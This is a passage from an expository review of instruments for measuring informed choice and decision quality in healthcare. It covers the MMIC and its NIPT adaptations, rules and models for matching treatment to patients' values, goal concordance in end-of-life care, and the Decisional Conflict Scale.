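In *The multi-dimensional measure of informed choice* (2002), Michie, Dormandy and Marteau tested the instrument on 225 pregnant women at two British hospitals. They replaced the sample medians with the midpoints of the scales. The knowledge threshold stayed at five correct answers out of eight, but favourable attitude answers no longer counted as negative.

The women filled in the MMIC before the test and a questionnaire on decisional conflict six weeks later. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items in a scale are related, was 0.68 for knowledge, just below the usual minimum of 0.7, and 0.78 for attitude. Women whose choices the MMIC had classified as informed later rated their decisions as more informed, better supported and of higher quality. The classification was not associated with anxiety, which suggests that the women classified as making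 informed choices weren't simply calmer.

The six-week result is the study's best evidence because the MMIC predicted a later outcome. But that outcome was how women felt about their decision, and people often feel informed when they aren't. All 225 women had also received a low-risk result, so none had to judge her decision after bad news, when a poor understanding of the test would matter most. The researchers called for studies of other groups, decisions and results.

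### A simpler version for people with less education

Dormandy, Tsui and Marteau introduced a simpler questionnaire in *Development of a measure of informed choice* (2007). They tested it on 79 pregnant women offered screening for sickle cell disease and thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders. Each woman completed the simpler questionnaire, the standard one and an interview.

Women who showed good knowledge in the interview averaged 6.8 on the simple knowledge test, compared with 3.2 for the others. Attitude scores also differed between women the interviewers judged positive and those they judged negative. The simple version classified 54 percent of choices as informed and the standard version 51 percent. The 33 women with less education found the simple version easier, while the 46 with more education had no preference.

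The confidence interval for the difference between the two rates is −11 to 19 percentage points, so the study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference. Two versions can also produce similar rates while classifying different women as informed. Still, there seems little reason to use the harder wording if the simpler wording works.

### Adding deliberation

The MMIC classifies a choice as informed if the person knows the facts, likes the test and has it, even if they gave the decision no thought. This worried people who work in prenatal care when non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT) became available. NIPT examines fragments of DNA in the mother's blood for signs of Down syndrome and two rarer conditions. It is much more accurate than the older blood test and carries no risk of miscarriage. But pregnant women give blood often, and they might accept one more sample without considering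 what they would do with the result.

Lewis and colleagues adapted the MMIC for NIPT with a panel of clinicians, counsellors, midwives and patient organisations. They wrote 12 knowledge questions. To pass, a woman had to answer at least 9 correctly and know which conditions NIPT screens for. They dropped the pleasant-or-unpleasant scale, added scales for how desirable and how reassuring women found the test, and left out women with neutral attitudes. They also added six questions on deliberation, covering whether a woman had considered alternatives and consequences and weighed the pros and cons.

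The study took place in eight British maternity units, and 585 women provided usable questionnaires. Of the women included in the calculation, 89 percent had made an informed choice. Without the deliberation questions, the figure was 94 percent. Of the 58 women who had made an uninformed choice, 32 hadn't deliberated, 24 knew too little, and 11 had a negative attitude; some failed on more than one criterion. The original MMIC has no deliberation questions, so it would have classified the choices of women who failed only on deliberation as informed.

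Lewis and colleagues checked the questionnaire against interviews with 45 of the women. The results differed for five women, and each time the questionnaire was too strict. One of these women had accepted NIPT quickly because she had already done her thinking when she agreed to the earlier screening.

This offers limited reassurance because the sample included so few poor choices for the questionnaire to detect. The interviewers judged that 43 of the 45 women had good knowledge and 44 had deliberated. The researchers supported their knowledge pass mark by comparing the average scores of women judged to have good and poor knowledge (11.1 and 6.0), but the second group contained only two women.

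The high rate may also be due in large part to the care these women received, which included up to 30 minutes with a dedicated midwife. In the later study of routine care, ordinary maternity staff counselled women at six English clinics, and 76 percent of the women made an informed choice. All of them had a high-risk result from earlier screening. In the first study, high-risk women had made informed choices slightly more often than the rest, so the difference in patients probably doesn't explain the lower rate.

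Krohn-Hansen and colleagues describe problems with adapting such an instrument for a new country. A translation error removed "unlikely" from a question about what a "highly unlikely" result means, and they noticed only when women in trial interviews found the question confusing. Women also disliked the repeated word "test" in the questionnaire because it made them feel that the health service was examining them.

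In a pilot with 120 women, alpha was 0.63 for knowledge, 0.98 for attitude and 0.82 for deliberation. The low figure for knowledge isn't very troubling, since a woman can know one fact about a test without knowing another. The figure for attitude is so high that the five scales may all measure nearly the same thing.

### When nearly everyone has the test

Almost 98 percent of the women in Lewis and colleagues' study had NIPT, and 88 percent had a positive attitude to it, so attitude and behaviour were very likely to agree. Of the 467 informed choices, 466 were to have the test. Only 13 women declined all further testing, which is too few to show whether the instrument works for people who decline.

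In *Couples’ experiences with expanded carrier screening*, every respondent took a test for gene variants that could cause inherited disease in their children. Of these respondents, 98 percent had a positive attitude to the test and 86 percent had made an informed choice. When everyone takes a test, the observed agreement between attitude and uptake and the agreement expected by chance both equal the share with a positive attitude, so kappa is zero however attitudes are divided. Because nearly all respondents had attitudes that matched their choice, the rate of informed choice depended almost entirely on how many passed the knowledge test.

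High agreement can still be informative if enough people decline. *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test*, a Dutch study, found that 99 percent of choices matched the woman's attitude. Most women had been screened, so chance alone would produce about 84 percent agreement. But nearly all of the 47 who declined had a negative attitude, and kappa calculated from the published counts is about 0.95, far above the 0.21 from 2001. The comparison somewhat overstates the Dutch result, because the classification covered only 514 women, while more than 700 had answered the knowledge questions. The missing women probably include many with neutral attitudes, for whom a match is hardest to define.

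### Is a single verdict worth having?

Ghanouni and colleagues object to combining the three measures into a single classification, as well as to the cut-offs. They imagine a new leaflet that explains overdiagnosis in breast screening better than the old one. Women who read it know more about overdiagnosis and feel less positive about screening, but attend just as often. Reporting the three results separately would show better knowledge and a notable change in attitude. On the MMIC, the extra knowledge might not take many women over the knowledge cut-off, while women whose attitudes had turned negative but who still attended would be classified as making an uninformed choice. The new leaflet could therefore appear to produce fewer informed choices than the old one.

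*Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, a Danish trial, took a similar view. It used the MMIC's four attitude scales but analysed knowledge, attitude and attendance separately and calculated no overall rate.

A panel can agree on the cut-offs before anyone sees the results, as Lewis and colleagues' panel did. This stops anyone from choosing cut-offs to suit a conclusion, though it doesn't make them correct. Researchers can also publish results for several cut-offs, and report rates with and without deliberation. Health services may still want one number that they can follow over time, and the fall from 89 to 76 percent was a useful warning about NIPT in routine care. The table of eight cells shows whether the women who knew the facts also acted on their attitudes, which averages can't show. It seems better to publish that table than to choose between a single rate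 and three separate averages.

### The 2026 umbrella review

Sprosen and colleagues conducted an umbrella review, which collects systematic reviews instead of individual studies. They screened 10,434 records and included 16 reviews, 15 of which listed their studies, 456 distinct studies in all. They found no agreed definition, and they found that researchers often wrote a new questionnaire when a tested one already existed, a complaint in 10 of the 16 reviews.

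Researchers also measure knowledge much more often than the match between patients' choices and their values, though the definitions require both. In the review of 86 decision aid trials, 60 measured knowledge and 13 measured this match. Two other reviews covered only research on this match, and just 4 percent of the studies in one and 20 percent in the other reported whether patients had made an informed decision overall.

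There is little evidence that the instruments work. Most decision aid trials don't report reliability or validity. One review of 16 measures of informed consent found that the items within each were consistent with one another, but only one measure had been shown to be distinct from measures of other things. Sprosen and colleagues rated 10 of the 16 reviews they examined at high risk of bias, mostly because the reviewers hadn't assessed the quality of the studies they included.

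They nevertheless consider the MMIC the most suitable current instrument for measuring informed choice, because it covers both knowledge and fit with values. They acknowledge that its cut-offs are arbitrary, its categories are crude and it leaves out deliberation, and that researchers have validated it less widely than the main questionnaire on decisional conflict. Their recommendation therefore rests more on its coverage than on proof that it classifies people correctly.

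They also suggest using a knowledge questionnaire, the decisional conflict questionnaire and the MMIC's four attitude scales together as an alternative. This would give a fuller picture of how people decided, and researchers could report the parts without combining them into a verdict. A newer instrument, the Amsterdam Informed Decision-Making Scale, accounts for how much information each person needs, which might ease the problem of setting one pass mark for everybody. Its developers have so far presented it only in a preliminary conference poster.

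## Calculating whether a choice matches the patient's values

An attitude score shows that a woman favours a screening test, but not why. To find out whether an option suits a patient's reasons, researchers have to ask about those reasons separately, usually by having patients rate or rank attributes such as pain relief and recovery time. They then apply a matching rule to the answers to judge whether the option the patient chose or received fits what matters to them.

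Suppose a man rates pain relief at 9 out of 10 and avoiding surgery at 6, and has his knee replaced. Whether his choice matches his values depends on how much relief it takes to outweigh a dislike of surgery. The two ratings don't include that information, so the rule for calculating a match has to specify it.

Karen Sepucha and Elissa Ozanne reviewed the existing methods in 2010, and Winn, Ozanne and Sepucha updated the review in 2015. *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care* (Chua, Berler and colleagues, 2025) builds on the scheme from that update and illustrates it with a dying patient. She might say that she wants to be comfortable, which is an outcome, or that she wants hospice care, which is a treatment. Or she might answer questions from which researchers calculate that hospice would suit her best. Researchers can compare any of these with the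 care she received, the care her clinicians intended, or both. A patient can get the hospice place she asked for and still be in pain, so two studies that both report "concordance" may have measured different things.

Few trials measure whether the choice matches the patient's values. Sepucha and colleagues found such a measure in 13 of the 86 trials they reviewed, and Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Improving?*, found one in 12 of 49 newer trials. For seven of those 12 measures, the trial reports cited no earlier instrument, and only one measure came with any evidence of validity.

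Six of the 13 older trials used the MMIC, but some had changed it a good deal. In the version that Sepucha and colleagues describe, patients passed if they knew enough, felt clear about their values and could name the option they preferred. This version doesn't check whether the preferred option matches the patient's values, so a patient who felt clear that she wanted to avoid surgery but named surgery as her preference would pass if she knew enough.

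### Comparing a stated preference with the treatment received

The simplest rule is to ask patients which treatment they want and check whether they got it. In *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, a Danish trial in people with severe hip or knee osteoarthritis, patients were asked a week after the consultation and could answer surgery, no surgery or unsure. The researchers counted patients as matched if they wanted surgery and had it, or wanted to avoid it and did. They counted everyone who was unsure as mismatched.

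That last decision is hard to defend for a preference-sensitive choice. A patient who sees the options as about equally good may have understood them well, but under this rule no treatment could match her preference.

*An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement*, a trial protocol, uses the same comparison with different timing. Patients state their preference right after the consultation, and researchers check which treatment they receive over the following 12 months. Someone still on a waiting list at the end of the year would count as mismatched, as would someone who sensibly changed her mind after her knee improved.

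Both trials combine the match with a five-question knowledge test to decide whether a patient made a good decision. The protocol requires a score of at least 60 percent, or three correct answers, while the Danish trial requires more than 60 percent, or four correct answers. A patient with three correct answers could therefore be counted as having made a good decision under the protocol but not in the Danish trial.

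Comparing the treatment a patient prefers with the one they receive is easy to understand and needs no statistical model. It works well for checking whether a health service gives people what they ask for, but it leaves out their reasons. A man who wants a new knee because he wrongly believes it will last forever counts as matched if he gets one. A preference recorded after the consultation may also mostly reflect what the surgeon recommended.

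### Rules fixed in advance

Researchers can instead decide beforehand which options suit which values. *Concordance between influential adverse treatment outcomes and localized prostate cancer treatment decisions* does this for men choosing between treatment and active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it progresses. The men reported how much influence each possible side effect had on their decision. The rule was:

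| Side effects with "a lot of influence" | Choices that count as a match |
|---|---|
| None | Any active treatment, or surveillance |
| Bowel problems only | Surgical removal of the prostate, or surveillance |
| Any others | Surveillance only |

Anyone can check this rule, and it doesn't depend on what other patients did. However, surveillance appears in every row, so a man who chooses it can't be classed as mismatched, whatever he answers. The rule also includes only the harms of treatment. A man who worries a lot about incontinence, but even more about leaving a cancer in place, will be classed as mismatched if he has surgery, even though he has weighed the two concerns as decision aids encourage people to do.

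Another fixed rule uses the attribute the patient ranks first. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024), 282 people who had had other cancers imagined choosing between surgery and targeted radiotherapy for early lung cancer. For participants who ranked six attributes, the researchers used the top-ranked one to determine which treatment each participant was expected to prefer. If a participant ranked survival first, they used the second-ranked attribute, because survival was about equal for both treatments. They counted a participant as matched if the participant's stated preference agreed with the expected one. Yılmaz and colleagues call this a proxy and acknowledge that relying on a single priority is a limitation.

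### Adding up the attributes

A utility model uses all the attributes. Each one gets a weight showing how much the patient cares about it, each option gets a score for how well it does on that attribute, and the products are added up:

utility of an option = sum of (weight × score)

The option with the highest total is the one that fits the patient's values best.

A hypothetical patient facing the lung cancer decision divides 100 points among three goals. She gives 40 to certainty that the treatment has worked, 35 to avoiding side effects and 25 to getting back to daily life quickly. Suppose surgery does better on certainty and radiotherapy does better on the other two. If the better option for each goal scores 1 and the worse one scores 0, surgery gets 40 points and radiotherapy gets 60. Researchers who looked only at her top priority would expect her to prefer surgery.

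Weights can come from direct questions or from conjoint analysis, which infers them from people's reactions to described combinations of attributes. *Outcomes associated with matching patients' treatment preferences to physicians' recommendations* uses conjoint analysis to compare patients' preferences with their doctors' recommendations. This measures whether the doctor's advice suited the patient, not whether the patient chose well.

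The main advantage of a utility model is that it uses the individual patient's own weights. It still relies on the researchers' list of attributes and their scores for each option. It also assumes that enough of one good thing can always make up for the lack of another. That seems reasonable for trading recovery time against pain, but less so for a patient who, on religious grounds, wouldn't accept a blood transfusion in exchange for any amount of pain relief.

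### Predicting treatment from importance ratings

Sepucha and her colleagues took a statistical approach in the Decision Quality Instruments, a family of questionnaires for particular decisions, including joint replacement, back surgery for a herniated disc and breast cancer treatment. Each contains a knowledge test and a set of goals to rate. The joint replacement version asks patients to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it is to relieve pain, to not be limited in what they can do, and to avoid surgery, prescription medicine, over-the-counter medicine, a long recovery and the costs of surgery.

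The researchers then fit a logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether the patient had surgery, from other information. The treatment matches if the estimated probability is above 0.5 and the patient had surgery, or if it is 0.5 or below and the patient didn't. All other patients are mismatched.

An invented model with two goals shows how this works. It first calculates the log-odds of surgery, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of having surgery divided by the probability of not having it:

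log-odds = −0.5 + 0.5 × (importance of pain relief) − 0.4 × (importance of avoiding surgery)

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

| Pain relief | Avoiding surgery | Log-odds | Probability of surgery | Treatment that counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.94 | Surgery |
| 6 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | Surgery |
| 6 | 7 | −0.3 | 0.43 | No surgery |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.62 | Surgery |

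The first patient is straightforward. The next two differ by a single point on one rating, which reverses the verdict, although 0.52 and 0.43 are both too close to 0.5 to predict the treatment with much confidence. People don't rate their goals that precisely. When Sepucha and colleagues sent the joint replacement questionnaire out again after four to six weeks, the intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone had repeated their answers, was between 0.72 and 0.81 for six of the goals and 0.55 for avoiding a long recovery. A patient near the cutoff could easily be classified as matched one month and mismatched the next, after the same operation.

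The patient in the last row gave both goals the maximum rating. She hasn't indicated which she would give up for the other, but the model predicts that she will have surgery because pain relief has the larger coefficient. A patient who rated both goals at 4 would get a probability of 0.48 and a prediction of no surgery. Both patients rate the goals as equally important, but they get opposite predictions because one of them uses higher numbers.

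### How well the joint replacement model did

In the real study, 382 patients who had decided about joint replacement within the past two years rated the seven goals, and 73 percent had received the treatment the model predicted. Predicting surgery for everyone would have been right for 62 percent, because 235 of the 382 had had surgery. Kappa, calculated from the published percentages as for the MMIC, is about 0.42. The researchers tested the model on the same patients they had used to fit it, which usually makes a model look somewhat better than it is.

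Two goals predicted surgery after adjustment for the others. Each extra point of importance given to not being limited multiplied the odds of surgery by 1.58, and each extra point given to avoiding surgery multiplied them by 0.81. A patient who rated avoiding surgery 10 therefore had about an eighth of the odds of a similar patient who rated it 0. But asking how important it is to avoid surgery is close to asking whether the patient wants surgery, so this part of the match has the same weakness as the MMIC's attitude scales.

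The timing of the ratings also matters, because patients gave them a median of 11 months after the decision. Those who had had the operation rated the importance of avoiding surgery 3.9 on average, compared with 6.7 for those who hadn't. Some of that gap probably existed before the decision and influenced it. But a woman who is walking comfortably on a new hip has little reason to say that avoiding surgery is important to her, even if she was terrified of it beforehand.

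The same doubt affects the best evidence for the score. Of the patients whose treatment matched the prediction, 68 percent said they would definitely make the same decision again, compared with 52 percent of the rest. The matched patients may have chosen better, or patients whose surgery went well may have been pleased with the decision and also rated their goals in a way that favored surgery. Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge that patients might have rated their goals differently at the time of the decision. Their randomized trial collected ratings before treatment, which would have avoided this problem, but too few of its patients preferred to go without surgery to fit a model.

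### Other patients' choices become the standard

A more basic problem is that the model's weights come from what the patients in the sample did. A coefficient shows how strongly a goal was associated with having surgery, which may differ from how strongly that goal should count in the decision. Sepucha and colleagues point out that the weights describe the whole group and that individuals may weigh their goals differently. The group as a whole can also give a goal too much or too little weight.

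A model fitted to patients' actual choices can count misinformed choices as matching their values. For example, 100 patients might all rate pain relief 6 and avoiding surgery 7, and 70 of them might have surgery because their surgeons exaggerated its benefits. The model would estimate a 0.70 probability of surgery for anyone with those ratings, so the 70 would count as matched and the 30 who declined would count as mismatched. If better information had led only 30 to have surgery, the model would predict no surgery, and the patients who declined would count as matched instead, although nobody's values had changed. Once most patients make the same mistake, the match rate rises as more of them make it.

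Fitting the model only to well-informed patients would help, because the average patient in the joint replacement study scored below the researchers' suggested pass mark for knowledge. But even well-informed patients can share a bias, for instance if they all see surgeons who favor operating.

The constant in the equation also depends on the proportion of the sample who had surgery, which is partly a result of recruitment. The researchers recruited patients through hospital registries and newspaper advertisements, and selected them to include at least 100 who had had surgery and 100 who hadn't. If researchers had recruited twice as many surgical patients for each non-surgical one in the invented model, its constant would rise by about 0.7, the natural logarithm of 2. The predicted probability of surgery for the patient with ratings of 6 and 7 would rise from 0.43 to 0.60, changing the prediction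 from no surgery to surgery.

The real model also included which joint was affected. A knee patient's odds of surgery were about a third of those of a hip patient with the same ratings. If the hip patient's probability was 0.60, the knee patient's would be about 0.34, so surgery would count as matching the hip patient's values but not the knee patient's. There may be good medical reasons for the difference, since the two operations have different results. But it could also reflect surgeons' habits, and the model doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

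Some researchers use regression without classifying individuals. Sepucha and colleagues describe two trials, from 1999 and 2008, that measured how well patients' values as a whole explained their choices. This avoids the arbitrary line at 0.5 but doesn't solve the main problem, since values and choices can be strongly associated even in a group of patients who have all been misled in the same way.

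### Ratings that don't involve a trade-off

Patients commonly give every goal a 10. In the joint replacement study, 71 percent gave the maximum rating to relieving pain and 77 percent gave it to not being limited. Lee, Wetschler and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring decision quality*, found the same ceiling effect, meaning that answers bunched at the top of the scale, for two of the five goals in a similar questionnaire on chemotherapy for early breast cancer. If nearly everyone gives a goal the same rating, that rating can't help explain why they chose differently.

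The problem is worse in end-of-life decisions. Howard, Bansback and colleagues surveyed 810 patients aged 50 and over at 20 Canadian family practices for *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* (2017). Patients rated from 1 to 10 how important various things would be to them in considering treatment near the end of life, and chose among five levels of treatment, from comfort care alone to every possible measure including resuscitation. Three statements had a median rating of 10: being comfortable and suffering as little as possible, having more time with family, and not having death prolonged.

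Of the 12 pairs of statements that the researchers expected to be negatively correlated, four had a small but statistically significant positive correlation. Wanting to live as long as possible had a slight positive correlation with caring about comfort (0.08), although the researchers had expected a negative one because treatment that prolongs life often causes suffering. Wanting a long life was unrelated to wanting to avoid machines and tubes (0.02).

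The ratings barely predicted which treatment patients preferred, so a matching rule built on them would do little better than guessing. The researchers used a rank correlation, for which 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for the different statements ranged in size from 0.03 to 0.13. When the researchers merged the three middle levels of treatment into one, in case patients hadn't understood the differences, the correlations rose only to between 0.11 and 0.29.

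Howard and colleagues conclude that patients may not recognise that they have to make trade-offs. This is probably true of some patients, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. A person who wants both a long life and a comfortable one is right to rate both 10, because the questionnaire had no question about which they would give up. People who tend to give high ratings also raise all the correlations, which could hide a real conflict between two goals. The participants were also mostly healthy, with an average age of 66, and many had perhaps never considered the situation they were asked about.

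The obvious remedy is to make people rank the attributes, divide a fixed number of points among them or choose between described options. Howard and colleagues recommend testing such methods. Yılmaz and colleagues point out that people rank the top and bottom of a long list reliably but not the middle. A demanding exercise may also change what people say they value, so it is harder to treat their answers as a record of values they already held.

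### Asking whether care fits the patient's goals

Researchers who study serious illness and old age call this match "goal concordance". They often can't compare a single choice with a list of values, because care consists of many decisions over months and the patient may be too ill for a long questionnaire.

*Leveraging the electronic health record to identify delivery of goal-concordant care* uses medical notes instead of questionnaires to measure concordance. The patients were adults admitted to three hospitals with at least a 50 percent predicted risk of dying within six months. Researchers classified the goal in each documented discussion as comfort, maintaining or improving function, extending life, or unclear. Pairs of doctors then read the notes and put the care that followed into the same categories. Care was concordant if its category matched the goal's. The doctors agreed on the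 category of care 95 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.92, which shows that the method is reliable. However, it can only find goals that somebody discussed and wrote down.

Other researchers ask the patient or a family member. Chua and colleagues reviewed 63 studies of this kind, with 20,630 participants, and found 44 distinct measures used a total of 67 times. In 37 of those uses, the researchers took the answer as given, and in 26 they calculated concordance, mostly by simple matching. None of them worked out a preferred treatment from a patient's other answers, as the utility and regression methods do.

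The most common approach, used in 40 of the 67, is to record an outcome that the patient wants and then ask how far they achieved it. Goal Attainment Scaling works this way. It appeared in 11 studies, mostly of people with dementia or other cognitive impairment. It suits patients whose goals are personal, and it is probably more meaningful to them than an abstract rating of importance.

However, using it to measure whether someone chose well brings back the problem with judging decisions by their results. The hill walker with the infected knee would report failure, and someone whose pain went away by itself would report success, whatever treatment they had chosen.

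Thirteen of the 67 measures didn't ask for the patient's goals. Most of these asked whether the care had followed the patient's wishes. This lets a patient or relative take into account reasons that no questionnaire lists, but nobody else can check the answer, and it may depend on how the illness turned out or how kind the staff were. In a quarter of the 67 measures, only the caregiver answered, so the researchers also had to trust that this person knew what the patient wanted.

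### What a mismatch can mean

In the joint replacement study, 41 percent of the patients who hadn't had surgery had ratings that predicted they would, and 18 percent of those who had had surgery had ratings that predicted they wouldn't. Some of these patients may have chosen badly, but there are several other explanations for the mismatch.

The questionnaire may have left out what mattered to the patient. The woman who declines a knee replacement because she looks after her disabled husband might rate pain relief at 9 and avoiding surgery at 3, since the operation itself doesn't worry her. The invented model would then give her a 0.94 probability of choosing surgery, so her refusal would count as a clear mismatch. The real questionnaire would do only slightly better. It includes an item on avoiding a long recovery, which she would rate highly, but that goal had almost no effect on the prediction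 once the others were included.

Developers can make such omissions more likely when they shorten a questionnaire. Sepucha and colleagues considered deleting any goal that fewer than 20 percent of patients put among their top three. Only 6 percent of surgical patients and 9 percent of the others put avoiding costs there. Dropping that goal would hardly change the average prediction, but cost may be the only thing that matters to a patient who can't afford the operation. *Clarifying Values*, a systematic review of exercises that help patients work out what is important to them, also warns that fixed lists of attributes may leave patients no room to add their own.

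Researchers may omit family opinion as well as family duties from the values they measure. In the Canadian survey, respecting the wishes of other family members about one's care had a median importance of 7 out of 10. If researchers ask only about length of life and suffering, a man who would prefer comfort care but accepts more treatment because his daughter isn't ready to lose him may seem to have chosen against his values. Whether he acted on his values or gave in to pressure depends on how he sees the decision, and researchers can't tell that from his ratings of treatment outcomes.

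Patients may also make a choice their ratings don't predict because they trust their doctor. A woman whose rated goals predict surgery might accept her surgeon's advice to wait because he knows something about her heart that the questionnaire doesn't cover. Deferring to him can be a considered choice, but it can also mean that she never told him what she wanted or that he didn't ask.

Sometimes patients choose the option that suits them but can't get it. Sepucha and colleagues note that some of the 41 percent might still have surgery later, in which case they were counted as mismatched only because they were surveyed early. Trenaman and colleagues say that relationships, practical constraints and emotions influence real decisions, and argue that researchers should consider how these fit into the definition of a good decision.

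These explanations call for different responses. A value missing from the questionnaire requires a better questionnaire, a waiting list requires more surgeons, and a misunderstanding requires a better decision aid. Researchers could distinguish many of these explanations by recording both the option each patient wanted and the one they received, and by asking patients with a mismatch why those options differed from each other or from their ratings.

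Without that information, the match rate is more useful for comparing randomized groups than for judging individuals. Waiting lists, family duties and omitted values should affect both groups about equally, so a difference between them probably comes from the decision aid. The aid may, however, have changed how people fill in the ratings rather than how they choose. Sepucha and colleagues also propose using their instrument to audit hospitals, but patients aren't randomly assigned to hospitals. A hospital with poorer patients and longer waits could have a low match rate even if its patients decided as well as patients elsewhere.

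## Measuring doubt, satisfaction and regret

A patient whose ratings don't match her treatment may still be sure that she decided well. Researchers can ask her directly, using questionnaires on doubt, satisfaction and regret. These are quick to fill in and can be used for almost any decision, which is probably why they are popular. Of the 86 trials that Sepucha and colleagues reviewed, 47 used the Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire on doubt. Far fewer measured values concordance.

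### The Decisional Conflict Scale

Annette O'Connor, who had helped to define the "effective decision" in 1989, developed the Decisional Conflict Scale a few years later. Her *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) describes decisional conflict as uncertainty about which course of action to take. Patients first mark the option they prefer, or "unsure", and then rate how strongly they agree with 16 statements in five subscales.

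| Subscale | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3 | "I know the benefits of each option." |
| Values clarity | 3 | "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me." |
| Support | 3 | "I am choosing without pressure from others." |
| Uncertainty | 3 | "This decision is easy for me to make." |
| Effective decision | 4 | "I expect to stick with my decision." |

Each answer scores from 0 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree":

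score = 25 × (sum of answers ÷ number of statements)

The total score and each subscale score range from 0 (no conflict) to 100. O'Connor reports that people who score below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, while those who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about going ahead.

Someone who ticks "agree" for all 16 statements on the Decisional Conflict Scale scores 25 out of 100. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* (Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues, 2016) counts 25 or more as clinically significant conflict, so this person would be classed as conflicted even though she agreed that she was informed, sure and satisfied. The total can also hide serious doubt. A patient who strongly disagrees with the three uncertainty statements and strongly agrees with the other 13 scores 100 for uncertainty but only 18.75 overall.

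The SURE test, a four-question version for clinics, has yes-or-no answers, and a single "no" counts as conflict. O'Connor gives results for 1,474 patients whose clinics had referred them to video decision aids. Of those who answered "yes" to everything, 96 percent had chosen a treatment. Among those with at least one "no", the share was between 54 and 66 percent, and it didn't fall steadily as the number of "no" answers rose. The test seems better at detecting whether a patient has any doubt than at measuring how much.

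The full scale is fairly reliable, and people who have put off a decision score higher than people who have made one. O'Connor also cites a thesis by Qiao Sun, which found that with each one-unit rise in conflict, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay, 5 times more likely to express regret and 3 times more likely to fail a knowledge test. The unit is presumably one step on the older 1-to-5 scale, equal to 25 points on the current one. The figures are probably odds ratios, since if 2 people in 100 changed their minds without the rise, 59 times as many would be 118 in 100. Either way, conflict was much more closely related to changing one's mind or delaying than to failing a knowledge test.

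Researchers can give the scale before a decision, after it or both, and the timing has a large effect on the scores. *20th Anniversary Ottawa Decision Support Framework* (2020), an overview of reviews covering more than 250 studies, found that average scores start high and drop soon after people decide, even without extra information. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, patients' average conflict fell from 57 to 10 after ordinary counselling, and from 43 to 9 after counselling with an aid. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found that the aid had no effect. Without a comparison group, they might have credited it with the 34-point drop. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years*, a review, found that most studies don't report when in the decision they measured conflict, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

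### Feeling clear about values

The values clarity subscale measures how clear patients feel about their values. It is sometimes mistaken for a measure of values concordance, which is whether a patient's choice matches those values. A patient can feel clear that avoiding surgery matters most to her and then have surgery. Another may feel torn to the end between pain relief and a quick recovery and still choose the option that suits her better. In comparisons of values clarification methods, the type that produced the most values-concordant choices did no better than the others at reducing decisional conflict.

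One of the "effective decision" statements, "My decision shows what is important to me", comes closer to measuring whether a choice matches the patient's values. Like the questions on whether care followed a patient's wishes, it can reflect reasons that no questionnaire lists, but the patient judges the match herself, based on what she believes about the options. The man who thinks his new knee will last forever could strongly agree, as could anyone who has never heard of the alternative.

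The "informed" questions are weak because patients can feel informed without being so. In the SURE results, 98 percent of the patients with knee osteoarthritis said they knew the benefits and risks of each option, but in the joint replacement study, fewer than half of the patients knew how often serious complications occur.

### Whether an aid should reduce conflict

Many trials treat a fall in conflict as a success. Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, call this goal conceptually untenable and propose dropping it. They argue that some conflict is part of deciding well. A preference-sensitive decision means giving up one good thing for another, and a person who sees that clearly has reason to feel torn. If a leaflet told the hill walker about infections and repeat operations, she might be less sure than before, but she would be deciding better.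 Omitting those risks would probably lower her conflict score.

The psychological theory behind the scale partly supports this objection. O'Connor took the idea of decisional conflict from Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who argued in 1977 that moderate conflict prompts people to look for information and weigh their options, while people who feel none may carry on as they were. Shepherd (2022), in *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research*, likewise describes uncertainty as an experience that can be helpful or harmful.

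Low conflict can also have causes other than careful thought. Most patients in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* reported low or moderate conflict. The researchers suggest that patients may have seen treatment of the tumour as the only real option after talking to their oncologists. In *Women’s Experiences and Preferences for Service Delivery of Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing*, 20 percent of women who declined the test had high conflict, compared with 3.5 percent of those who accepted. The women who declined may have understood the choice less well, thought harder about it, or found it uncomfortable to turn down something nearly everyone accepts.

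In her manual, O'Connor replies to Nelson and colleagues by separating the difficulty inherent in a decision from changeable factors that make it worse: missing information, unclear values, and pressure or lack of support. She argues that an aid should reduce these factors and leave the inherent difficulty. This is a good defence of three of the subscales, but not of the total score, which falls when a patient agrees that the decision is easy, even though someone who understands a knee replacement may not find the decision easy.

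Another reply is that high decisional conflict is associated with delay, regret and blame. O'Connor cites a study in which men were 19 percent more likely, for each unit of conflict, to blame their doctor if they skipped a prostate cancer test and things went badly. These associations don't show that lowering conflict would prevent these outcomes, because a harder decision could cause both. Delay also isn't always a failure, since many people with a worn knee can put off surgery for years.

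The best reason to reduce conflict may be that it is unpleasant. Patients interviewed for *Cancer Patients’ Experiences of Burden when Involved in Treatment Decision Making* felt burdened by their lack of medical knowledge, by not knowing whether treatment would work for them, and by the difficulty of picturing side effects. An aid can help with the knowledge and perhaps with the picturing, but it can't honestly remove the uncertainty about whether treatment will work. Relieving distress is worthwhile, but it is different from helping someone choose well, and the total score doesn't distinguish between the two.

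### Satisfaction with the decision

Satisfaction scales are less common. In the 86 trials, the Satisfaction with Decision scale and a similar scale about the decision process each appeared four times. The first has six statements, covering whether people felt informed, whether the choice fitted their values and whether they expect to carry it out. One of these, "I am satisfied with my decision", is also the last item on the Decisional Conflict Scale, so any correlation between the two scales is partly due to the shared item.

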